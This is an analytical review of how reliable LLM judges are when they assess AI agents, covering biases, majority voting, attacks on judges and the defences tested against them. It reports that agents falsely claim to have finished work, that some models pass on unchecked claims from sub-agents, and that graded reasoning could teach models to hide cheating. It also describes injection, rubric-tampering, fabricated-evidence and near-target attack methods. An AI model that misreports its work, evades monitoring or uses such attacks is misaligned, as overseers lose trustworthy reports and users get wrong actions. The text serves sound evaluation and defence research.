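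The wording of the instructions also matters. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and tested them on 10 questions with both of his judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of those changes could be noise on close questions, since he took only 20 votes per prompt. Both judges are also old models now.

For agent judges, the evidence comes from larger changes than rewording. In the mobile study, changing the judging method made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less strict. In the Amazon study, Qwen3 32B's style scores varied a lot in Strands Evals and hardly at all in PromptFoo. A consistency figure therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, view and settings, and a developer who changes any of these has to measure consistency again.

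### Language, and *BabelJudge*'s damaged trajectories

*BabelJudge* tests several of these effects without human labels. It takes a good answer, damages a copy and asks the judge which is better, so the correct choice is known in advance. The five kinds of damage are cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names, and repeating sentences to make the answer longer. The judge sees each pair in both orders.

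The study tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages.

| Language | Correct choices | Same choice in both orders | Preferred the padded copy | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% | 0.550 |

In Swahili, reversing the order of the options changed the judge's choice more than half the time. Yet its overall preference for one position was small in every language, with win rates differing by at most 9 percentage points between the two orders.

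The reliability score combines these measures. If $a$ is the share of correct choices, $c$ the share of pairs with the same choice in both orders, $\Delta$ the difference in win rate between the two orders, and $v$ the share of padded copies that the judge prefers, then

$$R = (0.6a + 0.4c)\,(1 - 0.8|\Delta|)\,(1 - 0.7\max(0,\, 2v - 1))$$

The last factor lowers the score only if the judge prefers the padded copy more than half the time, so it had no effect in any of these languages. A judge could choose the worse, longer answer 40% of the time without a direct penalty.

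The paper claims that accuracy understates the gap between Hindi and Swahili. It gives the gap in reliability as 23 points, but its table shows 16.4 points, slightly less than the 17.5-point gap in accuracy. The sample is also small, with only 10 original answers per language. Each padding figure is based on 40 verdicts, and in English the judge preferred the padded copy in three of them. The drop in Swahili is large enough to take seriously for this judge, but it is weak evidence about larger, newer models.

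*BabelJudge* also applies the method to agents, with nine ways of damaging a correct trajectory. The table applies them to the electricity bill.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Alter an argument | The agent pays $94 instead of $84 |
| Swap one tool for another | It calls the email tool where it should call the payment tool |
| Insert a call to an undefined tool | It calls a payee-checking tool that doesn't exist |
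| Remove a required argument | The payment has no account number |
| Add a meaningless argument | The payment includes a setting for colour |
| Drop an intermediate step | The agent pays without opening the email |
| Alter a tool's result | The confirmation shows a different amount |
| Stop halfway | The run ends after the agent opens the email |
| Repeat steps | The agent opens the same email three times |

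*BabelJudge* uses the judge's choices to calculate how often the judge prefers the correct trajectory overall, how often it does so when arguments are wrong or missing, and how often it notices an undefined tool. The pairs with repeated steps measure the judge's bias towards longer runs.

The paper reports no results for trajectories, so its claims that judges favour longer runs, miss undefined tools and overlook wrong arguments are predictions. Judges do not always overlook wrong arguments, since Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught all 50 invented arguments.

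Some of the labels are also questionable. A run with one step missing may be just as good if the step was unnecessary. When the altered text is a tool's result, the agent hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The two formats *BabelJudge* uses to show trajectories to a judge, as illustrated in the paper, don't list the available tools. A judge would have to guess that a plausible-sounding tool was undefined, so a low score on that test could reflect the missing information more than the judge's ability.

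### A judge's own outputs, and new versions

Earlier research found that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it. Ayyagari found a possible recent case on Arena-Hard, where Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own answers above Qwen3-235B's, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B's higher. However, a length limit had cut off some of the answers, so the judges may have disagreed because they treated incomplete answers differently.

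Yagubyan's GPT-4o-mini judge favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 pairs. He interprets this as a preference for the first position, but GPT-4o-mini had also written that answer, so self-preference could be part of the explanation. Self-preference could also have affected the Amazon study's detection test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no judge from another company for comparison.

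A new version of a judge can also change the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed about which model was better in roughly 5 of 45 pairs on Arena-Hard, compared with about 2 when Ayyagari reran the same version. The newer version was stricter, averaging 7.64 out of 10 on MT-Bench instead of 8.33. A developer who used a fixed pass mark could see more failures after the upgrade even if the agent hadn't changed. Developers can't always keep the old version. Ayyagari had planned a similar comparison for Gemini, but the older version was withdrawn from the platform during the study.

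### What a majority vote can fix

An obvious remedy is to ask for three verdicts and take the majority. If each verdict is wrong with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of the verdicts are:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If each of three verdicts has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability $0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. But if all three verdicts are wrong on the same runs, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

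Real judges are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that a judge always misses the fault in 10% of runs and makes independent errors on the rest, for a total error rate of 20%. Taking the majority of three votes reduces the error rate to about 13%, but no number of votes can bring it below 10%. Voting makes things worse on a run where the judge is wrong more often than right. If each verdict on that run is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

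Yagubyan measured how often fewer votes matched the majority of 50 verdicts from the same judge. One vote matched it 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and 11 about 95%. He calls the mismatches incorrect, but the 50-vote majority could itself be wrong, so his results show how many votes it takes to find a judge's usual verdict.

That helps explain why voting didn't improve results on the invented promises in Mohammadi's study, where the judge kept accepting the same false claims. Combining votes from different models can help more, because their errors are less likely to coincide. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores on all three runs for 94% of items, but two different judges agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.627. Disagreement between models doesn't guarantee that a majority vote will be more accurate, though. Cao and colleagues'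 vote of three models barely improved on GPT-4o alone, which had few errors to correct.

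## How can hostile text change a verdict?

Someone who writes text that the judge will read can try to choose which run it gets wrong and whether the verdict is too lenient or too harsh, whereas accidental errors occur on whichever runs happen to confuse the judge.

This is possible because a language model reads everything as one sequence of tokens. The formula $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$ keeps the material under assessment, $x$, apart from the developer's instructions, $C$. In practice, software joins the two before the model reads them:

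$$\hat{y} = J(C \oplus x)$$

where $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other. Developers usually put labels around the untrusted part, and AI companies train their models to give the developer's instructions priority over instructions in outside content. But the labels are just more text, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail.

Ordinary security measures don't help much against hostile text. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a digital signature proves who submitted a text and that nobody altered it on the way. Hostile text passes both checks because it was part of the original submission.

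Hostile text can work as an instruction or as evidence. A judge that ignored every instruction in a stranger's email could still accept a convincing bill with the wrong account number as genuine.

### Who controls what the judge reads

The table shows who writes each part of a judge's input and which error that party might want.

| Part of the input | Who writes it | Error that party might want |
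|---|---|---|
| Instructions and rubric | The judge's developer | Neither, but someone who tampers with them could cause either |
| The request | The user | Usually neither; false acceptance if the judge enforces a rule the user wants to get around |
| Emails, web pages and files | Third parties | False acceptance of an action that benefits them, or false rejection of one that benefits a rival |
| Confirmations and other tool results | The service's operator, often with third-party text inside | False acceptance, for example of an order that the service never completed |
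| Reasoning and final reply | The agent | False acceptance, if passing verdicts earn it a reward |
| Details of a tool call | The agent, sometimes copying a third party's text | False acceptance |

Most research is about false acceptance, but a false rejection can also help an attacker. A shop could gain by planting a review on a rival's page that makes the judge veto purchases there. A judge that blocks many ordinary actions also gives users a reason to switch it off.

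The first row matters because developers often borrow or share rubrics. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, screened 863 works and reviewed 45, eight of which study attacks on judges. In one of the eight, Ding and colleagues subtly changed rubrics. The judge still did well on the benchmark used to validate it, but its accuracy on the targeted questions fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals, so human review might not have caught the changes.

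An attacker with access to the judge's training data can do even more. Tong and colleagues, also covered by the survey, found that corrupting 1% of that data tripled the score of an attacker's model. Most third parties lack this access and can only write text that the judge may later read.

### Four kinds of hostile input

Some hostile text addresses the judge and tries to replace its instructions. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Maloyan and Namiot tested several such attacks on five models. Average success rates were 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A simple attack worked better than one of the more complicated ones.

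Other text contains no instruction but has surface features that the judge associates with good work. Zhao and colleagues found that answers with almost no content could pass up to 80% to 90% of the time, even when GPT-4o or Claude 4 was the judge. In one training run that used such a judge for rewards, the model being trained learned to give these answers instead of real ones, without any attacker involved. The survey's explanation is that the judges tended to solve the problem themselves instead of assessing the answer they were given, and that larger models did this more.

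An attacker can also have a program search for text that changes the verdict. According to the survey, Shi and colleagues succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on average against four open models this way, while the best handwritten attack reached about 40%. Text tuned on a small open model also worked against Claude 3 Sonnet 88% of the time and GPT-4 79%. Three detection methods missed 40% to 100% of the attacks.

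Fabricated evidence makes a false claim look true. A forged bill can do this without instructions to the judge or unusual wording, so it need not look like an attack. Fabricated evidence is an obvious risk for agents that handle payments, but the survey has no separate category for it, and the existing tests cover only simple versions, such as a made-up source at the end of an answer.

### RobustJudge and the cost of defences

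Li and colleagues built RobustJudge, a framework that tests 15 attacks and eight defences on 13 models. The tasks include translation, summarisation, programming, mathematics and general knowledge. For each question, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, which people confirmed was poor. The researchers then tested whether an attack could make the judge raise that answer's score or prefer it to a good reference answer.

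The strongest attack succeeded 94.55% of the time when four judges scored translations one at a time, and 51.06% of the time when they compared two translations. These figures need care, because the two tests define success differently. For single answers, the researchers calculate

$$0.1\,(s' - s) - (q' - q)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the attack, and $q$ and $q'$ are separate measurements of the answer's quality. Any positive result counts as a success. If a judge raises a poor answer from 2 to 3, the attack has succeeded, even if the pass mark is 6. An attack can also succeed without raising the score at all, if the added text lowers the measured quality and the judge fails to mark the answer down.

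This helps explain the results for GPT-5, the newest OpenAI flagship in the study. Attacks succeeded against it 82.82% of the time, but the average shift was only 0.1184, or about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. A shift of that size could change the ranking of close competitors but would often leave a pass-or-fail verdict unchanged. The open model gpt-oss-120B did worse, with a success rate of 92.10% and an average shift of about 2.6 points.

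In comparisons, an attack counts as successful whenever the judge fails to choose the reference answer. This includes mistakes the judge would have made anyway, and a judge that chose at random would give the attack a 50% success rate. Still, the judges should nearly always have preferred the good answer, so a rate of 51% is a serious failure.

In comparisons, three attacks misled judges about 70% to 74% of the time on average when the task was to summarise text or code, but only 28% to 31% of the time for logic, mathematics and factual recall. A summary can be good in many ways, so there are more ways to mislead a judge about it. This suggests that a judge may be harder to mislead when it has to verify a definite fact, such as the amount of a payment, than when it has to decide whether an agent did a good job.

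Li and colleagues tested the defences on translations in six language directions. For defences that filter out suspicious text, "normal judging preserved" in the table is the share of harmless answers accepted. For the other defences, it is the extent to which ordinary scores stayed the same.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Split words into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
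| Filter out answers with improbable passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Have another language model look for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Filter out answers that are improbable overall | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Separate trusted and untrusted text with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Put delimiters around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Warn the judge about attacks | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Repeat the instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |

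The reductions reported for seven of the eight defences imply that about 59.7% of the attacks succeeded without a defence. The four simple changes to the prompt therefore had no measurable effect. The paper reports a 6.5-point reduction for the eighth defence, reserved markers, but the success rate with them was the same 59.7%.

The other four defences stopped many attacks but badly disrupted ordinary judging. Li and colleagues recommend the language model that looks for attacks as the best compromise, but it rejected a third of the harmless answers. It has the best score, 30.3%, on their combined measure, which averages the share of attacks that still succeed and the share of normal judging lost. A judge with no defence would score about 29.9%, slightly better, because it loses no normal judging.

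Whether the defence is worth using therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For payments, a successful attack does much more harm than an unnecessary interruption, so a developer might accept many false alarms. For a benchmark with few dishonest entrants, throwing out a third of the honest answers would do more damage than the attacks.

The wording of the judge's prompt also made a large difference. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed to choose the reference 37.5% of the time with a simple prompt and 96.25% of the time with a more detailed one. Li and colleagues then searched for a better combination of prompt components and cut the 96.25% failure rate to 14.17%. On OpenChat-3.5, the model they used for the search, the new prompt failed more often than the detailed prompt they had started from, averaging 6.1% over three attacks compared with 2.1%. That result conflicts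 with their claim that the new prompt consistently beats existing ones.

The study also tested a commercial judge, Alibaba's PAI-Judge. Standard attacks barely changed its scores, but a more elaborate one moved the overall score of a single flawed answer between about 4 and 8 out of 10. One example can't show how often this happens. The study didn't test attackers who know which defence they face and adapt to it, so the defences could do worse in practice than in these tests.

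### An apology that makes a reply look safer

Text can mislead a judge even if nobody intended an attack. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) studied judges that decide which of two chatbot replies is safer. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge may have learned to associate apologies with safety. The researchers put an apologetic refusal in front of replies and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content.

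One study used 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. Its 11 judges came from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families.

In one test, the judge compared each reply with a copy that had an apology added. The correct verdict was a tie. The score was the apologetic copy's win rate minus the original's, so an unbiased judge would score 0. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83 and Claude 3 Haiku 67. Command R Plus showed almost no bias, at −2, while the smaller Command R favored the original replies and scored −49.

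These numbers overstate the effect on ordinary comparisons because the two texts differed only in the apology. In a more realistic test, the judges compared replies from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's replies. That model's win rate rose by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 13 with GPT-4o. The win rate changed by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. Developers often compare models that differ by less than this, so a habit of apologising could make one model look safer than another when it isn't.

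The study also tested a simple form of fabricated evidence, a false claim of authority with a made-up source. No judge showed a meaningful preference for replies that used it, and several marked them down. This is only mildly reassuring, because a fake citation attached to a harmful reply is much easier to dismiss than a forged bill that matches the user's request.

A judge's agreement with human labels did not predict its resistance to any of these additions. If most of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by treating apologies as a sign of safety.

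### Have newer judges improved?

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of eight automatic judges that each assessed one reply at a time. The researchers added fixed text before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, and used a program to check that the replies themselves had not changed.

A brief refusal placed before a harmful reply reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A false claim that the material was for a university course reversed 12.3% of correct verdicts by Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for filtering harmful content. Hostile text never changed more than 1.2% of verdicts by another safety model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is less than changed when the model judged the same reply again.

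When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. It fell to 1.7% when they used a different rubric, which instructed the same model to ignore tone and framing and assess only whether the reply contained usable harmful content. The original rubric had already warned about refusals followed by harmful details. As in RobustJudge, warning the judge was not enough, but asking it a narrower question may work better.

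Adding text that made harmless refusals sound dangerous reversed no more than 2.3% of any language model's correct "safe" verdicts. For these judges, it was easier to cause a false acceptance than a false rejection.

The most recent results come from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), in which the worse of two answers included a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts for both GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a recent but small model. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.6's figure was 1.1%.

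He also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing text and cost much less to run. The note reversed between 0% and 49% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model. A model's ordinary accuracy did not predict how vulnerable it was. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions, DReX-Max scored 88.3% and Mercury-Decide scored 88.5%, but the note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts and 49% of Mercury-Decide's.

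Large current models therefore seem much harder to mislead with a simple note than the models of 2023 and 2024, although the studies used different attacks and can't be compared directly. Subramanian wrote the notes himself and did not adapt them to each judge, whereas a determined attacker could keep revising the text until it misled the judge.

All of these tests also used single replies. An agent's trajectory can contain many web pages and emails, and the judge has to work out what the agent did with them. Low error rates on short answers may not hold for trajectories.

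### Keeping web text away from the judge

Google's User Alignment Critic sees the user's goal and only metadata about the proposed action. Like the judge in Claude Code's auto mode, it doesn't see the raw web pages that the agent reads. Parker says the critic has less context than the planner but a simpler job, since it only has to approve or reject the action.

Let $g$ be the user's goal, $m$ the metadata and $u$ the text of the web page. If the isolation works,

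$$\Pr(\text{approve} \mid g, m, u) = \Pr(\text{approve} \mid g, m)$$

Once the goal and the metadata are fixed, the wording of the page doesn't affect the verdict. This is a stronger guarantee than prompting a judge to ignore instructions, because it doesn't depend on the judge's behaviour. This approach should work well when an attacker makes the agent do something clearly unrelated to the user's goal. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the agent tries to change a password, the critic can detect the mismatch without reading the page.

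An attacker can still influence $m$ through the agent, as with auto mode. Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly".

The loss of evidence is also similar. In the bill example, the metadata might include the account number but not the email needed to check it. If the metadata for the right and wrong payments look equally plausible, the critic can't tell the two apart. Google hasn't said in detail what the metadata contain, so the real critic may have more evidence than this.

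Besides using the critic, Google's Chrome scans each page for planted instructions, limits which sites the agent can use and asks the user before a payment. Asking the user helps only if they can recognise a wrong account number, and few people know their electricity company's by heart.

Neither Parker nor Berschadski (2026) gives error rates for the critic. Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2*, a Google post from August 2026, still describes the critic as seeing only metadata. It makes a bolder claim than Parker does, that the critic instantly vetoes the action if an attack tries to hijack the agent. Google has relevant data, because it generates malicious test sites automatically and uses the attack success rates to guide its engineering. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how many hijacked actions the critic approves or how many legitimate ones it blocks.

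### Wrong actions that stay close to the task

Attackers can aim for a result that closely resembles the correct one for the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these near-target attacks and presents NTBench, a benchmark for them.

In one banking task, the user asks for a recurring transfer to a given account for the amount they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50. A conventional attack would be designed to make the agent change the user's password, whereas the near-target attacks are designed to make it schedule the transfer for the wrong day or for 51.

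Formally, let $y_{\text{ref}}$ be a correct outcome, $d$ a measure of how much two outcomes differ, and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of incorrect or harmful outcomes. The near targets are

$$\{\,y : d(y, y_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon\,\} \cap \mathcal{D}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small distance. The second part of the definition matters because many outcomes near the correct one are also correct, such as the same answer in different words. Gong and colleagues did not calculate $d$ when they built the benchmark. They asked a language model for targets that kept most of the correct outcome, and then filtered out those that weren't actually wrong. When experts checked 600 of the remaining targets, they confirmed between 87% and 98%, depending on the type.

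The researchers tested seven models on ten sets of language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, and on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each attack was one fixed instruction in untrusted content, and each model faced three attempts per sample. The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded on AgentDojo.

| Model | Unrelated target | Incorrect near target | Harmful near target |
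|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as secure as Claude Opus 5 in the first column, but on incorrect near targets, attacks succeeded more than four times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist planted instructions, also did much worse on near targets than on unrelated ones.

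Part of the gap on AgentDojo could come from the scoring. A near-target attack that sought a tool call succeeded if the agent made the specified call with the right key details, whereas an unrelated attack had to produce the specified change in the environment. The language tasks avoid this problem because a language model scored the responses to all three kinds of attack, agreeing with human experts 91% to 93% of the time. On those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate still rose from 0.4% for unrelated targets to 33.0% for incorrect ones, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 2.4% to 19.2%.

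NTBench tests the models and agents that carry out tasks, and its agents ran without any added defence. It therefore does not measure the error rate of a goal check, which might have stopped some of these actions. But near targets are probably the hard case for such a check too.

A goal check tests whether the action matches the request, and in a near-target attack the two differ very little. A transfer of 51 to the right account clearly contributes to setting up the transfer, so it would pass a rule like Task Shield's unless the judge gave it no credit because of the amount. A check that looks only for dangerous actions is even less likely to flag a payment scheduled one day late.

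To catch the wrong amount, the judge has to know what the user usually pays for Spotify. The request and the proposed transfer don't show whether 50 or 51 is correct, so the judge needs the transaction history. In NTBench's example, the attacker's text is in the subject line of one of those transactions, so a judge that reads the history also reads the attacker's text.

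## Can an agent's own account of its work mislead the judge?

Many judges read the agent's reasoning and final reply, and either can be false. After sending $84 to the wrong account, an agent may write that it checked the account number when it didn't, either by mistake or because its training rewarded confident reports.

Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Judge*, measured how much an agent's reasoning alone can change a judge's verdict. They took 800 runs by web agents on tasks such as shopping and booking travel, altered the reasoning in the failed runs, and kept every action and screenshot the same. Nine judges gave verdicts on both versions.

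In one run, the user wanted a hotel stay starting on March 30, and the agent clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the mistake when given the agent's original reasoning. When given the altered reasoning, it judged the run successful, although the record still included the click on March 31.

The table shows the results for false claims of progress, the kind of alteration with the largest average effect.

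| Judge | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed, original reasoning | Failed runs passed, altered reasoning | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84% | 8% | 13% | 5.0 | 64% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 6% | 14% | 7.5 | 117% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 16% | 23% | 7.5 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 27% | 36% | 9.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92% | 36% | 53% | 17.2 | 48% |
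| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93% | 35% | 55% | 19.4 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 29% | 56% | 27.2 | 93% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 94% | 31% | 58% | 27.2 | 89% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91% | 42% | 78% | 35.8 | 85% |

The paper's abstract says that false acceptances rose by "up to 90%", which is a relative increase. If $f$ is the original false acceptance rate and $f'$ the rate with altered reasoning, the relative rise is

$$\frac{f' - f}{f}$$

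For GPT-4o, the relative rise in false acceptances is 27.2 divided by 29.2, or 93%. The largest relative rise is 117%, for o4-mini, which made very few false acceptances before the reasoning was altered. Even with the altered reasoning, it passed fewer failed runs than any other judge except GPT-5-mini.

Changes of tone that added no false claims had a smaller effect, with average rises of 3 to 7 points. Khalifa and colleagues also ran two live agents on 50 tasks, with instructions that differed only in the tone of reasoning they asked for. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overestimated the more confident agent's success rate by 22.9 points. Some of that error would have occurred without the confident tone, since GPT-4o also passes many failed runs with ordinary reasoning.

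A judge's accuracy on the original runs did not reliably predict how well it resisted misleading accounts. GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score on those runs (0.86 and 0.85), yet false acceptances rose by 27 points for GLM-4.1V and 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. Weak image reading explains only part of the problem, since GPT-4o's false acceptances still rose by 17.5 points when it received written descriptions instead of screenshots.

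The labels are a weakness of the study. For 300 runs they came from *AgentRewardBench*, but for the other 500 they came from GPT-5, which also read the agents' original reasoning. GPT-5 agreed perfectly with one human annotator on 50 tasks. However, two other models' scores on those tasks imply that only two or four of the 50 runs were in the positive class, presumably successes, so the check is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises that class. Wrong labels would probably distort the judges' ordinary error rates more than the increases in those rates, because each comparison uses the same runs and labels on both sides.

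### Warnings, rubrics and extra computation

The simplest defence was a prompt telling the judge to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. This reduced the rise in false acceptances from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to about 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried a rubric, adapted from WebJudge's method, in which the judge first lists the task's requirements. The rubric helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning. Several judges still had rises of more than 10 points with either defence.

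Both defences made judges reject more successful runs. The researchers put the increase at 10 to 20 points for strong warnings, so a strongly warned judge might reject 10 to 20 more of every 100 successful runs.

More computation brought smaller gains. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts instead of four reduced GPT-4o's rise from about 93% to 84%. The paper describes these figures as percentage points, but 93% matches GPT-4o's relative rise. If they are relative, using eight times as many verdicts reduced the rise only from about 27 points to 25.

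Longer reasoning worked better for Claude Sonnet 4. Its rise shrank from about 36% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 22% with 8,000, or from roughly 6 points to 3 under the same interpretation. Larger budgets gave inconsistent results. Khalifa and colleagues report that voting and longer reasoning require extra computation, but they don't report a loss of true successes.

They conclude that the warning and the rubric mainly make judges stricter, not better at telling real progress from false claims. For example, if a judge scores each run from 0 to 100 and passes anything above 50, raising the pass mark to 70 would prevent some false acceptances and cause some false rejections, but the scores would be no more accurate.

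The figures for GPT-4o fit this explanation. The warning reduced the rise in false acceptances by 9 points, about as much as the smallest loss of true successes that the researchers report for strong warnings. But that reduction excludes any benefit on runs with unaltered reasoning, so if the warning also led GPT-4o to accept fewer failed runs of that kind, the trade-off was better than it looks.

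Strictness also doesn't explain all the differences between judges. GPT-5-mini was stricter than GPT-4o, but it was also much better at telling successful runs from failed ones. With original reasoning, its pass rate was 8 points lower than GPT-4o's on successful runs and 21 points lower on failed runs. With altered reasoning, the gap on failed runs grew to 44 points.

### Should judges see the agent's reasoning?

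A judge can't be misled by reasoning it never sees, but hiding the reasoning can also make it miss more successful runs. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the original reasoning, the share of successful runs that o4-mini recognised fell by 13.6 percentage points. For the other five judges they tested, the share fell by between 3.2 and 6.2 points, and precision barely changed.

Judges may need an agent's reasoning to interpret its actions. A web agent's record may show only that it clicked element 147, while its reasoning identifies that element as the "Go" button. But in Ghafouri's study of simulated patient records, seeing the reasoning did not help judges overall once they could see the tool calls and responses. Reasoning may matter most where the actions are hard to read. Software could instead label each click with the button's text, but the website's owner writes that text and could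 use it to mislead the judge.

For most of these judges, removing the agent's reasoning looks like a better defence than warning them that it may mislead. Without the reasoning, GPT-4o loses 3.2 points of recall on successes but avoids a 27-point rise in false acceptances. With the warning, two thirds of that rise remains. Removal is harder to justify when the agent has no reason to mislead the judge, because the judge then loses useful context for little protection.

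When judges provide rewards during training, models may also learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. To prevent such evasion, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

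Suppose an agent writes that it will fake a test result, and a grader reads this and lowers the reward. Training could teach the agent to stop cheating, or to keep cheating without writing about it, so that its reasoning no longer reveals the cheating. Khalifa and colleagues worry about reasoning that misleads the grader, and OpenAI also wants to keep grading from making the reasoning unreliable as evidence.

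OpenAI does let other judges read the reasoning, namely monitors that look for misconduct and do not set the reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring of full trajectories, including the reasoning.

The two positions are compatible if monitors give more weight to reasoning that incriminates the agent than to reasoning that clears it. A monitor should take a stated plan to cheat seriously, because an agent has little to gain by inventing one. A claim to have followed the rules deserves much less weight, because a dishonest agent would make it too.

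Keeping reasoning away from graders is also hard to do reliably. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had access to recent models' reasoning during some of their training. OpenAI's analysis found no sign that this had made the models seriously harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

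Khalifa and colleagues used a separate model to alter the agents' reasoning, so it is uncertain how often agents would produce misleading reasoning by themselves. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers asked models to follow rules while reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time, and most models less than 10%. In their final output, models followed such rules 38% to 69% of the time.

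These results are reassuring about internal reasoning, but many agents write the "reasoning" in their records as ordinary output. The two live agents in *Gaming the Judge* did so, and changing the instructions was enough to make one of them sound more confident. The tests also measured what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they would learn over a long training run.

### False claims of completion

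The final reply is easier for a model to shape, and agents already make false claims in it without anyone asking them to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files. Every collection fitted within the models' input limits, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to lie.

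The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). This measure is lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file was enough for it to count as opened. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading, for a total of 80.4%.

Models differed in how often they falsely claimed a full review and how often they stayed silent about the gap. Claude Opus 5 claimed a full review in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in 10% but didn't mention the gap in 66%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

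Because a judge can't detect these false claims from the reply alone, Smyth and colleagues had a program use the tool results to list the files that had reached the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's claims with that list, so it didn't have to rely on the agent's account to decide whether a file had been opened.

False accounts can also spread between agents. According to a system card that Smyth and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 5 sometimes passes on unchecked claims from agents it delegates to. A judge reading the main agent's record may then see another agent's false claim presented as fact.

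OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of this kind of dishonesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model wasn't always honest with users about its actions. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview.

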